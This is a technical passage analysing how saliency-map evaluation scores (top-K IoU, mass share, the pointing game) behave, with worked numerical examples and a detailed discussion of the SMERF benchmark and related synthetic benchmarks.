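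Kim and colleagues avoid the mismatch in size with a top-$K$ threshold, where $K$ is the area of the object. A map that ranks every object pixel above every other pixel then scores 1, whatever the size of the object. But the size of the mask now comes from the annotation, so the score doesn't measure whether the map indicates how far the object extends. A nearly flat map and a sharply peaked one produce the same mask if they rank the pixels in the same order.

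Drawing a box around the largest connected patch, as in the localisation challenge, adds a second operation after the threshold. It treats the evidence as a single compact object and discards every other patch, however high its values. It also requires a map smooth enough to form large patches. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the gradient maps in their comparison first went through GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm, so that method's localisation error of 61.1% reflects the segmentation as well as the map.

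These rules can give very different results for the same map. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the object occupies 18 of them, and the map ranks all 18 above the background. The highest pixel has the value 100, the second 100/2, the third 100/3, and so on down to 1. The ranking is perfect, so any IoU below 1 comes from the threshold.

| Threshold | Pixels in the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% of the maximum | 6 | 0.33 |
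| At least 5% of the maximum | 20 | 0.90 |
| Average over 19 thresholds from 5% to 95% of the maximum | 1 to 20 | 0.18 |
| Top 25% of the image | 25 | 0.72 |
| Above the 70th percentile | 30 | 0.60 |
| Top-K, with K = 18 | 18 | 1.00 |

The averaged score is so low because nine of the 19 thresholds select a single pixel, so an IoU of 0.16 under that protocol may be much better than it looks. The example also fits what Nguyen and colleagues found when they turned Grad-CAM maps and the maps of a perturbation method into boxes. Both methods did best at 0.05, the lowest threshold they tried.

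### What top-K IoU measures

With a top-K threshold, the mask and the region both have $K$ pixels. If a fraction $p$ of the mask lies inside the region, they share $pK$ pixels, and their union has $K + K - pK$. The $K$ cancels:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{pK}{2K - pK} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

Top-K IoU therefore depends only on the share of the $K$ highest-valued pixels that land in the region. Missed and surplus area are always equal here, because each selected pixel outside the region leaves one pixel inside it unselected.

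| Share of the mask inside the region | IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.5 thus requires two thirds of the selected pixels to be in the region, and a map with half of them there scores only 0.33. For small objects, a single pixel can decide whether a map passes. The smallest object in the SMERF images is a square of 4 by 4 pixels. A map passes with an IoU of 0.52 if 11 of its 16 selected pixels lie on that square, but fails with an IoU of 0.45 if only 10 do.

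Under this formula, IoU rises faster as $p$ gets closer to 1, so averaging it across images favors uneven performance. A method that puts 60% of the mask in the region on each of two images averages an IoU of 0.43. A method that gets one image exactly right and misses the other completely averages 0.50, although only half of its selected pixels, rather than 60%, lie in the regions.

The chance level follows from the same formula. If a map carries no information and its values are random, the expected share of selected pixels inside the region equals the region's share of the image, $a$. The score is then about

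$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{a}{2 - a}$$

For an object that fills 18% of the image, the chance level is 0.18/1.82, or 0.10. In the 64-by-64-pixel SMERF images, the larger of the two squares fills 2.4% of the image and has a chance level of about 0.01, so a score of 0.5 is very unlikely to be luck. For a region that fills two thirds of the image, the chance level is 0.5, and random maps would pass about half the time.

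When the mask has a fixed share $k$ of the image, regardless of the size of the region, the chance level becomes

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{ka}{k + a - ka}$$

In the video experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues, random maps had their peak in an annotated box in 44% of frames, so the boxes fill roughly 44% of a frame. With $k = 0.25$ and $a = 0.44$, the formula gives 0.19, which matches the score they measured for random maps on 300 clips.

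These shares also cap the score. A mask that fills 25% of the clip can cover at most 0.25/0.44 of the boxes, so even a map with all its highest values inside them would score only about 0.57. With the mid-sized network, the four saliency methods scored between 0.24 and 0.35. A map that always highlights the centre, using neither the video nor the model, scored 0.32, higher than two of the four methods and 0.01 below the one the paper introduces. As in the pointing game, comparing the methods only with random maps would have made all four look informative about where the objects are.

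### Boxes, outlines and correct maps that score low

The shape of the region matters more for IoU than for the pointing game, because the pointing game only requires the peak to lie somewhere in the region, whereas IoU requires the mask to fill it. If the region is a box, leaving out the background inside it lowers a map's score.

Scoring a mask against a bounding box instead of the object's outline lowers the score most for long, thin objects. A baseball bat 140 pixels long and 10 wide, lying diagonally across an image, covers 1,400 pixels, but the upright box around it measures 106 by 106 pixels and contains more than 11,000. A mask that traces the bat perfectly scores 1 against the outline and 0.12 against the box.

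The problem is milder in photographs of more ordinary objects. The scores below assume that an object's outline fills 18% of the image and its box 59%, the averages in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark.

| Mask | IoU with the outline | IoU with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the object | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Random pixels, as many as the region has | 0.10 | 0.42 |

When the region is a box, random pixels score higher than a perfect tracing of the object, partly because the random mask is as large as the box and the tracing is less than a third of that size. An IoU of 0.4 can therefore be a respectable result against outlines but no better than chance against boxes, so readers can't interpret a reported IoU without knowing which kind of region the paper used.

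Some maps highlight the edges of an object instead of its interior, and they get a low IoU even when the ground-truth mask follows the object's outline exactly. A classifier that recognises objects by their contours may well depend mostly on those edge pixels. If the object is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the map highlights a strip 5 pixels wide just inside its edge, the strip has 1,900 pixels, and its IoU with the filled square is 0.19. A top-K threshold set to the object's area keeps 10,000 pixels, so it adds 8,100 to the strip. If the rest of the map is flat, those pixels come more or less at random from the rest of the image, and in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the expected IoU is still about 0.19.

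Drawing a box around the largest patch would raise this map's score, because the box around the strip is the whole square. It would also raise the score of the tracing of the bat. It does not help when a classifier relies on one part of the object, such as the head of a dog. If the head fills 15% of the region and the map marks exactly the head, the mask scores 0.15, and a box around the head is still far too small. The contrastive maps of Zhang and colleagues had this problem. They scored best in the pointing game but did badly when boxes were drawn from them. A low IoU can therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses less of the object than the annotator marked.

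A high IoU can also be misleading when the region consists of several objects, because large objects count for more than small ones. White and colleagues give the example of a map that covers one large target and misses several smaller ones that also matter to the classification. Suppose an X-ray has one patch of fluid with 900 pixels and two with 50 pixels each. A mask that matches the large patch exactly and misses the other two has an IoU of 0.90. If the mask instead covers both small patches and half of the large one, it includes at least part of all three, but its IoU falls to 0.55.

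## A worked example: how a threshold erases a second object

A threshold can also hide an object outside the region of interest. Kim and colleagues made a small example of this to explain why they prefer mass share to IoU as the main score for SMERF. The example is simple enough to vary and to recalculate by hand.

### The map and its scores

The image contains object A, the primary feature, which the map should highlight, and object B, a secondary feature. The map gives every pixel of A the value 1, every pixel of B the value 0.8 and every background pixel 0.001. A has 247 pixels, so the top-K threshold selects the 247 highest-valued pixels, and the resulting mask is exactly A. The IoU is 1 for A and 0 for B, although A's share of the map's total mass is 0.75 and B's is 0.24.

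Kim and colleagues do not give the size of B or of the image in numbers, but their benchmark images have 64 by 64 pixels, and the larger of the two boxes in them has 10 by 10. With 4,096 pixels in the image and 100 in B, the background has 3,749 pixels, and B's mass share is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8}{247 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.8 + 3749 \times 0.001} = \frac{80}{330.7} = 0.242$$

A's share is 247/330.7, or 0.747. In an image of this size, B must have between 97 and 100 pixels to reproduce both published shares after rounding. The sizes are therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. All further figures for the example are calculated from these sizes, not taken from the paper.

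| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass share | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| IoU, top-K with K = 247 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| IoU, at least half the maximum | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| IoU, average over 19 thresholds from 5% to 95% of the maximum | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| IoU, top 25% of the image | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In the pointing game, any of A's 247 tied pixels gives a hit, and B does not affect the result. The map gives B four fifths of A's value, yet its IoU with B is 0. A random mask of 247 pixels would score higher, since it would contain about six pixels of B and have an IoU of 0.02 with it. By mass share, B gets about ten times what a completely flat map would give it.

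Choosing K separately for each object doesn't help. If the scorer selects only 100 pixels when scoring B, all 100 still come from A.

A threshold at half the maximum includes both objects in the mask, which then has 347 pixels. The IoU is 247/347 for A and 100/347 for B. A's score has dropped because B's pixels count as surplus. The IoU still doesn't measure how strongly the map highlights B, since any value from 0.5 to 1 would give the same result, and at 0.49 B would be excluded again.

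Averaging over 19 thresholds brings the scores close to the mass shares. B is in the mask at the 16 thresholds up to 80% of the maximum and drops out at the last three, so the average partly reflects B's value. A single cut-off discards this information, but using several can recover part of it.

### Changing the value of B

Kim and colleagues also vary B's value and show that its mass share rises as A's falls. The table adds the other scores for the same change, with K fixed at 247.

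| Value of B | IoU of A | IoU of B | Pointing game for A | Mass share of A | Mass share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | hit | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | hit | 0.821 | 0.166 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | hit | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | hit | 0.706 | 0.283 |
| 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.40 | miss | 0.702 | 0.287 |
| 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 | miss | 0.548 | 0.444 |
| 3.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 | miss | 0.448 | 0.545 |

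As long as B stays below 1, its IoU is 0. When B rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its pixels move ahead of A's in the ranking, so the mask includes all 100 pixels of B and only 147 of A. A's IoU falls from 1 to 147/347, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the pointing game changes from a hit to a miss if the scorer allows no margin around A. Yet B's mass share rises by only 0.004, and nobody could see the difference between the two maps.

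At exactly 1, A and B tie, so the result depends on how the software handles ties. Under the lenient tie rule in *Playing the Network Backward*, the map scores a hit for A and would also score one for B. If the software instead picks one of the 347 tied pixels at random, the pixel will land in A 71% of the time. A's IoU could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1, depending on which 247 of the tied pixels the software selects.

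Above 1, IoU again stops changing. B could have three times A's value or a thousand times, and A would still have the higher IoU. Mass share keeps changing, and B's share overtakes A's once B's value exceeds 2.47, the ratio of the two areas. Kim and colleagues treat a map as a failure when the secondary features have more mass than the primary ones. By their criterion, the original map with B at 0.8 is still a success, since more than half its mass is on A, but mass share also measures how much went to B.

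The example leaves out SMERF's blurring step, which can keep B from disappearing entirely. Suppose A is a solid rectangle of 13 by 19 pixels, and the scorer replaces each value with the average of a 3 by 3 block. A's interior stays at 1, but the pixels along its edges drop to about 0.67 because their blocks include background. B's interior stays at 0.8, which is now higher than A's edges. The mask includes 187 pixels from A and 60 from B, so the IoU is 0.61 for A and 0.21 for B.

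Blurring changes the value at which B appears, but B's score still jumps instead of rising gradually. With B at 0.6, its interior ranks below A's edges, and its IoU is only 0.01. Blurring also makes the result depend on shape, because thin objects lose more of their value to the background than solid ones.

### The ceiling on the second object's score

In the table, B's IoU never exceeds 0.40, however high its value. The limit comes from the mask, which has $K$ pixels because A does. If B has $s$ pixels, fewer than $K$, and $x$ of them are in the mask, then

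$$\text{IoU}_B = \frac{x}{K + s - x}$$

This increases with $x$, and $x$ cannot exceed $s$, so

$$\text{IoU}_B \le \frac{s}{K}$$

For B, the ceiling is 100/247, or 0.40. For an object of 16 pixels, the size of the smaller SMERF box, even a map that highlighted nothing else would have a secondary IoU of only 0.06, because the mask would still include 231 pixels outside the object.

If the secondary object is larger, its IoU is at most $K/s$, because the mask is too small to cover it. With the 16-pixel box as the primary feature and the 100-pixel box as the secondary, the maximum is 0.16. A secondary IoU of 0.5 is possible only if neither object is more than twice as large as the other.

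A low secondary IoU is thus partly a product of the metric, so it is weak evidence that a method ignores the irrelevant objects in an image, and comparing it with the primary IoU is unfair. When B outranks A completely, and A still outranks the background, A scores $(K-s)/(K+s)$. This is higher than B's $s/K$ whenever B has less than about 41% of A's area. In the example B has 40.5%, which is why A kept a narrow lead even with B at three times A's value.

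In the SMERF experiments, secondary IoU stayed low even when primary IoU fell. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the thresholding, which favours the primary object and tends to discard signals from others. The difference in size is another reason. Dividing B's IoU by its ceiling would correct for size, but the corrected score would still jump from 0 to 1 as B's value passed A's.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

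What the threshold hides depends on whether the classifier uses B.

Suppose first that a controlled experiment has shown that the model uses only A. The value on B is then the saliency method's error, and top-K IoU doesn't detect it. A method that leaves B at the background level gets the same perfect score as one that gives it 0.8 or 0.99, so a benchmark that ranks methods by top-K IoU would report a tie. A's share of the saliency mass does differ, at 0.98 for the first method, 0.75 for the second and 0.71 for the third.

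Now suppose the classifier does use B, though somewhat less than A. The map is then right, and the threshold hides a real cause of the prediction. For the baseball bat classifier, A could be the bat and B the glove. Someone who outlines only the bat gets an IoU of 1 and concludes that the model recognises bats by the bat alone. They would have no warning that it might do worse on a photograph without a glove. Kim and colleagues point out that finding such mismatches between a model and people's expectations is one reason to use saliency maps.

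Including the glove in the region would fix the second case. With both objects marked, the region and the mask each have 347 pixels, and the map scores 1 because it highlights both. But someone who already knows that the glove matters needs the map less.

Mass share keeps the evidence, but it can't distinguish the two cases because B's share is 0.24 in both. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as removing B from the image and checking whether the class score changes.

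Computing B's share also requires an outline of B. If only A has an outline, the scorer learns that a quarter of the map's total lies outside A, but not whether it is concentrated on a second object or spread thinly over the background. A map with no second object and a value of 0.022 on every pixel outside A would give A the same share of 0.75.

Comparing averages has a similar limitation. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) scored Grad-CAM maps on images with outlined objects by subtracting the average value outside the object from the average inside it. This difference helped to discover spurious background features automatically, which is what the bat example calls for. But in the example with A and B, the difference is 0.978 when B is at 0.8 and 0.999 when B is at the level of the background, because B is too small to change the outside average much.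 The difference is better suited to detecting reliance on large parts of the background than on one small object.

### The case for thresholding

Ignoring low values can also be an advantage. If the background in the original example rises from 0.001 to 0.1, A is still ten times as bright as its surroundings, and a person looking at the heatmap would find the objects just as easily. But the values of the 3,749 background pixels now add up to 375, more than A and B together. A's mass share therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.35 and B's falls to 0.11, while the top-K IoU stays at 1 for A and 0 for B.

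A background value of 0.045 is enough to push A's share below one half, the level that Kim and colleagues require for success. They also raise the background in their example, in some cases above the objects, and take low shares for both objects to mean that most of the signal comes from the background. With the background at 0.1, that interpretation is correct for the total signal but misleading about any single pixel.

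If the background is flat, subtracting the lowest value brings A's share back to 0.76. Random noise between 0 and 0.2 has the same average as the flat background but a minimum close to 0, so the subtraction changes almost nothing and A's share stays at about 0.35. Top-K IoU is unaffected because none of the noise reaches the level of A.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives another reason to use binary maps. It sets the highest-ranked share of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 so that it can apply an image segmentation technique that gives mathematical guarantees about each map. The paper acknowledges that the binary map does not reflect the absolute attribution values. It cites earlier work in which discarding low values improved the guaranteed robustness, and takes this as a sign that relative ranks matter for interpretation.

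That argument supports using the ranking more than it supports a single cut. The ranking in the example puts A first, B second and the background last. A 247-pixel mask has only two levels, and it groups B with the background.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, take the opposite view and treat diffuse values as visual noise that a score should count. They divide a map into a focus area of its highest-valued pixels and a noise area. If two maps show the object equally well, Huang and Liu prefer the one with less of its total value in the noise area. To compute their score, they restore the image's pixels onto a blank image in stages, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. At each stage, they multiply the restored pixels' share of the map's total value by the model's probability for the class. The score is the average of these products.

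One of Huang and Liu's illustrations uses a focus area of 40% of the image. In the two-object example, a focus area of that size holds 99% of the map's total when the background is at 0.001, but only 65% when it is at 0.1. Their score would therefore penalise the brighter background, much as mass share does, and they would regard the unchanged IoU as a defect.

Whether the total should decide the score depends on what the saliency method's values mean. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the pixels, so the total is meaningful, and 3,749 small contributions may together outweigh 247 large ones. A gradient map contains derivatives, which are not shares of the class score. Their sum depends heavily on how much background the photograph contains, so there is less reason to let it decide the score.

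Thresholding has a further advantage when the model depends on both objects. If the region covers A and B but the map leaves B at the background level, the mask has to fill its last 100 places from tied pixels, only two or three of which will be in B. The IoU drops from 1 to about 0.56. Mass share hardly changes (0.985, compared with 0.989 when B is at 0.8), because nearly everything the map highlights is still inside the region. IoU penalises the map for missing part of the region, whereas mass share only penalises value outside it. An IoU of 0.56 would still pass the usual cut-off, however.

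*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for using both scores. Its maps explain a network that classifies voltage disturbances, such as sags and spikes, so they assign a value to each point in time instead of each pixel. The region of interest is the set of time points where the simulated disturbance exceeds a small tolerance. It is an expected region because it comes from the simulation, not from a test of the network.

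They select as many time points as the disturbance has, which is equivalent to a top-K threshold. They argue that this avoids confounding where the map points with how much it selects, as a mask of fixed or arbitrary size would. They call IoU and mass share complementary because IoU measures overlap regardless of the size of the values outside the disturbance, while mass share depends on those values and needs no mask.

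Their results show how far the two scores can diverge. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the signal. In eight of the 15 disturbance types, the disturbance fills nearly the whole signal and almost every method has an IoU of 0.997. On the other seven, the average scores were as follows:

| Method | IoU | Mass share |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.15 |
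| LIME | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Occlusion ranks first by IoU and last by mass share. Chen and colleagues explain that LIME can concentrate its values inside a disturbance without covering all of it. Occlusion's low mass share means that about 85% of its total saliency lies outside the disturbance. Some of that may be weak, harmless background values, as in the example with the brighter background, and some may be strong values in the wrong place, but neither score can distinguish between them.

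The choice of score also affects their main result. They averaged the occlusion maps of five separately trained networks and found that the average matched the disturbances better than a single network's map did. Over the same seven types, IoU rose from 0.26 to 0.30, and it increased in all five test sets. But mass share fell from 0.17 to 0.15, so the claim of better alignment holds only for IoU.

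Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter summary, which had the opposite effect. They replaced the average with a low quantile at each time point, which is high only where the five networks largely agree. Compared with averaging, this raised mass share to 0.19 and lowered IoU to 0.27. They suggest that the networks agree on the core of a disturbance but not on its edges, so the quantile lowers the values at the edges. The mask still has to be as long as the disturbance, so it may include points outside the disturbance in place of those edges.

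The same disagreement occurs for video. Trędowicz and colleagues found that an existing method, MambaLRP, had the best pointing game score and IoU, while their own method, READ, had the best mass share. MambaLRP's peak was more often on a hand or object, but READ put a larger share of its saliency inside the boxes. This pattern held for every network size they tested, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model. A paper that reported only one of these scores could have ranked either method first.

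## What thresholding hid when the model's reasoning was known

When IoU and mass share disagree about a photograph or a video, it is hard to tell which is misleading, because the region of interest is only where people expect the evidence to be. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to follow rules the researchers had chosen, then scoring the same maps with both metrics. Their benchmark, SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), dates from 2021 and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2022.

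### Images, rules and networks

Each SMERF image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows white objects at random positions on a black background. There are at most three objects: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images. Images in the same group differ only in where the objects are.

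A rule labels each group 0 or 1. The simplest rule gives the label 1 to every image with the large box and 0 to all others. The letters and the small box are equally common under both labels, so a network can get all 12 groups right only by responding to the large box.

Kim and colleagues call a rule simple if it depends on one object and complex if it depends on several. They used two simple rules and five complex ones. Under one of the complex rules, if the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the large box is absent, the label is 1 when the letter is B and 0 when it is A.

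| Rule | Label | Groups with a label | Lowest test accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box (simple) | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Letter (simple) | 1 for B, 0 for A | 8 | 1.00 |
| Both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 | 0.97 |
| Conditional 1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides | 10 | 0.95 |
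| Conditional 2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides | 10 | 0.91 |
| Conditional 3 | With the small box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Conditional 4 | With the large box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.92 |

Some rules cover fewer than 12 groups because they need a letter that some images don't have. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, using 2,000 images per group for the simple rules and 15,000 per group for the conditional ones.

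They then tested each network on 400 or 500 new images from every group. Comparing two groups that differ in a single object works as a controlled experiment. Under the large-box rule, adding the large box to an image with a letter B must change the network's answer, while adding a B to an image with the large box must not. The network made no errors on this test. The networks for the complex rules followed them less strictly. Under Conditional 3, the network got 10% of the images with both boxes and a B wrong.

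The rule also determines which objects a map should highlight. For an image with the large box and a letter, the large-box rule makes the box the primary feature and the letter a secondary one. When the label is 0 because an object is missing, there may be nothing to highlight. Under the both-boxes rule, nine of the 12 groups have nothing to highlight, so they have no primary score.

As before, a map succeeds if more than half of its mass is on the primary features, and it fails if more of its mass is on the secondary features than on the primary ones. A map can also do neither, for example with 40% of its mass on the primary features, 10% on the secondary ones and the rest on the background.

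### Results by mass share

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting variants. Under the simple rules, most put an average of more than half of the mass on the primary feature. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and two older methods that modify the backward pass (deconvolution and guided backpropagation).

These averages hide poor results in some groups. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group under both simple rules. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image.

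The primary mass share fell for every method under the complex rules. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients stayed just above 0.5 on average, while Grad-CAM fell further. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the change in each pixel. Kim and colleagues report that almost all methods failed more than half the time under these rules.

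LRP-ε, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, was the only method that succeeded in every group under a complex rule, and it did so only under the both-boxes rule. The count includes only groups that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects, and the both-boxes rule has two such groups, both boxes with an A and both boxes with a B.

Results also varied widely between groups under the same rule. Under Conditional 2, most methods succeeded when the small box was present without the large one, and the letter therefore determined the label. All of them clearly failed in a group with only the large box and in a group with both boxes, where the letter did not affect the label. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored lowest on the group with the large box and a B, where most gave the letter more mass than the box.

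These maps would be little help in finding out which rule a network follows, because integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object, whichever rule the network had learned. In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues showed four networks' maps for the same image and asked whether any of the networks relied only on the letter. Two did, but the maps did not make clear which two.

### The same maps scored by IoU

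Kim and colleagues also scored the maps by top-K IoU and describe the overall conclusions as consistent. By both scores, most methods do reasonably well under the simple rules and worse under the complex ones, and the same few gradient methods are weak throughout. For every method, the worst group under the complex rules also scores lower than the worst group under the simple rules.

The scores differ slightly on the best methods. Under the complex rules, no method reached an average IoU of 0.5, but three narrowly reached a mass share of 0.5. The scores may not really disagree, since an IoU of 0.5 requires two thirds of the selected pixels to be in the region.

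The more important differences appear when the primary and secondary scores are read together.

| Change | Primary mass share | Secondary mass share | Primary IoU | Secondary IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More objects in the image, same simple rule | falls | rises | little change | little change |
| A complex rule instead of a simple one | falls | rises | falls | stays low |

The first row is the clearest case of a threshold hiding something. Under the simple rules, every method had a lower primary mass share in the groups with more objects, although the network still relied on the same single object. IoU showed almost no such decline. These results would be consistent if the relevant object's pixels still mostly rank highest, while the other objects receive considerable values just below them. The map in the two-object example had the same pattern.

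Kim and colleagues describe the change as attribution moving from the relevant object to the irrelevant ones, but the relevant object's share can also fall when an irrelevant object gains value and every value on the relevant object stays the same. In both cases, the method has highlighted an object that doesn't affect the network's decision, and IoU doesn't reflect the error.

The second row shows a different problem. When the primary IoU falls, the mask must have gained pixels outside the relevant object, but the score doesn't show whether they lie on another object or on the background. The secondary IoU is supposed to show this, but it stayed low even though, by mass share, the irrelevant objects were clearly responsible. For some methods, the secondary share came close to 0.5 and about equalled the primary share.

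As in the two-object example, the sizes of the objects explain part of this. The 247-pixel object in that example is probably about the size of a letter. Suppose the large box is the primary feature, so the mask has 100 pixels, with half on the box and half on a 247-pixel letter. The IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, for the box and 50/297, or 0.17, for the letter. A reader would conclude that the map highlights the box twice as much as the letter, although the mask is split evenly between them.

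### What a map that ignores the network would score

Mass share also depends on object size, since a larger object collects more mass at the same brightness. Using each image as its own saliency map gives an estimate of this effect on SMERF. The objects are white and the background is black, so the map gives every object pixel the value 1 and every other pixel 0, and it contains no information about the network. The following shares are calculated here from the object sizes and are not results from the paper. They assume a letter of 247 pixels and cover the groups that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects.

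| Rule | Primary mass share by group | Groups above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.28 to 0.86 | 1 of 5 |
| Letter | 0.68 to 0.94 | 6 of 6 |
| Both boxes | 0.32 | 0 of 2 |
| Conditional 1 | 0.06 to 0.71 | 2 of 6 |
| Conditional 2 | 0.29 to 0.94 | 2 of 6 |
| Conditional 3 | 0.29 to 0.72 | 2 of 4 |
| Conditional 4 | 0.06 to 0.96 | 2 of 4 |

The average is 0.60 under the simple rules and 0.45 under the complex ones. Some of the decline that Kim and colleagues found therefore comes from the design, because the letter, the largest object, is more often irrelevant under the complex rules. A smaller letter would reduce the decline. Top-K IoU has the same bias. With ties between the white pixels broken at random and no blurring step, the image's average IoU falls from 0.48 to 0.35. Because the two scores share this bias, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

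The image also follows the pattern of most of the real methods under Conditional 2. It passes when the letter and the small box are present (primary share 0.94), but fails with the letter and the large box (0.29) and with all three objects (0.32).

Size does not explain all the results. Under the large-box rule, DeepLIFT and LRP-ε passed in all five groups while the image passed in only one, so those maps did contain information about the network. Kim and colleagues also compared the average value per pixel, which removes the advantage of large objects. The relevant object had the higher average in every group under the large-box rule, and irrelevant objects were occasionally slightly brighter under the letter rule. Under the complex rules, irrelevant objects were much brighter per pixel than relevant ones in some groups. Those failures are errors in the maps and not only an effect of area.

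### Other networks and backgrounds

The complex rules also needed a larger network than the simple ones, with four convolutional layers instead of three, because smaller networks could not learn them almost perfectly. The decline might therefore have come from the network rather than the rule. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with AlexNet and VGG16, two much larger convolutional networks. Both scores again fell under the complex rules, on average and in the worst group, which makes the size of the network an unlikely cause. They had to leave out DeepLIFT because its software did not support a type of layer that these networks use.

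They also tested networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Earlier work had suggested that gradient maps of such networks highlight irrelevant objects less. This was true for plain gradients and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, where both scored higher than before. Under the complex rules, all methods still did worse.

The black background mattered more. Kim and colleagues replaced it with random noise and then with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still learned the rules, with accuracies of 93% to 99% on the photographs. But the lowest mass shares dropped, and on photographs every method's share was far below 0.5 in its worst group, even under the simple rules. The further drop from simple to complex rules was smaller than on the black background.

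In SMERF, integrated gradients and methods that multiply the gradient by the image did better than plain gradients. Black backgrounds may explain some of their lead, since multiplying by the image always gives black pixels zero attribution. Integrated gradients does the same when its baseline, the blank starting image, is black.

In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues provide evidence that the baseline matters. They set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they know exactly what it uses. Their images had a very dark grey background (20 on a scale up to 255), which is much closer to black than a photograph of a stadium is. Integrated gradients failed their test with a black baseline and passed with one that matched the grey.

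Kim and colleagues conclude that results on black backgrounds are a rough upper limit for more realistic images. That is plausible, but they report only mass share for the new backgrounds, so some of the drop could come from low saliency values spread across the background, which top-K IoU would have excluded.

### What the accuracy test leaves open

The regions in SMERF are better grounded than boxes drawn by annotators, but testing the network's accuracy does not fully establish what it uses. The test checks only the predicted label, while a saliency map explains a class score. Adding a letter could lower the score for the correct class without changing the label. A map that gave the letter some value would then be right, but SMERF would count that value as an error.

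The conditional rules are also ambiguous in some groups. Under Conditional 2 as written, the boxes determine the label of an image with both boxes and a B, and the letter is irrelevant. But the small box and the B also guarantee the label 1, whether or not the large box is present. A network that used those two objects would give the same answers in every group, and a faithful map of it would highlight the letter.

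The both-boxes rule does not have this ambiguity when both boxes are present, because removing either box changes the label and changing the letter never does. Every method except LRP-ε still fell short in at least one of the rule's two groups. The hardest group under Conditional 2, with the large box and a B, is also unambiguous, because removing the box changes the label but removing the letter does not.

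Zhang, Li and colleagues raise a related objection to synthetic benchmarks that infer what a network uses from its accuracy. They trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. SMERF's comparisons between groups are a stricter test than overall accuracy because they add and remove whole objects, but they can't show which part of an object matters. If the network recognised the large box by its corners, a map highlighting only the corners would have a mass share of 1 and a low IoU.

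SMERF is also limited because it used only convolutional networks, and the two larger ones, AlexNet and VGG16, date from 2012 and 2014. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, and in the 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the ranking of saliency methods changed considerably between networks. SMERF's ranking of methods is therefore mostly of historical interest. Its comparison of the two scores is more relevant today, because a top-K mask discards lower values in the same way whichever network produced the map.

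### Related benchmarks since SMERF

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a later benchmark of this kind, also used 64 by 64 images, but with shapes made of four blocks on noisy backgrounds. It compared 16 methods on three types of network and included maps made without using the network, such as the image itself and the output of an edge detector. When the shapes could move and rotate on a background of smoothed noise, the edge detector beat nearly all of the methods.

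The smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the network can use a background pixel next to the shape to estimate and subtract the noise, even though that pixel alone carries no information about the class. Clark and colleagues call such pixels suppressors and count any importance given to them as an error, because they define importance by a statistical link with the class. A map can therefore be marked wrong for highlighting pixels that the network uses. The researchers derived their expected regions from how they generated the images and did not verify them by testing the network.

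Clark and colleagues had both a top-K score and mass share, and they moved the top-K score to the appendix. They argue that a network may need only part of a shape, and that a score should not penalize a map for leaving out the rest. Mass share meets that requirement. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on the same images and adds brain scans with artificial lesions, where the anatomy makes the background even more complicated.

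## How much the score depends on the threshold chosen

Papers that rank saliency methods by IoU often use a single threshold, and a different threshold can change the ranking. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold on one integrated gradients map, for a SMERF image containing a letter (the primary feature) and the large box. The map's IoU with the letter varied considerably with K, the number of pixels selected. K is usually set to the object's area, which they considered intuitive but still somewhat arbitrary.

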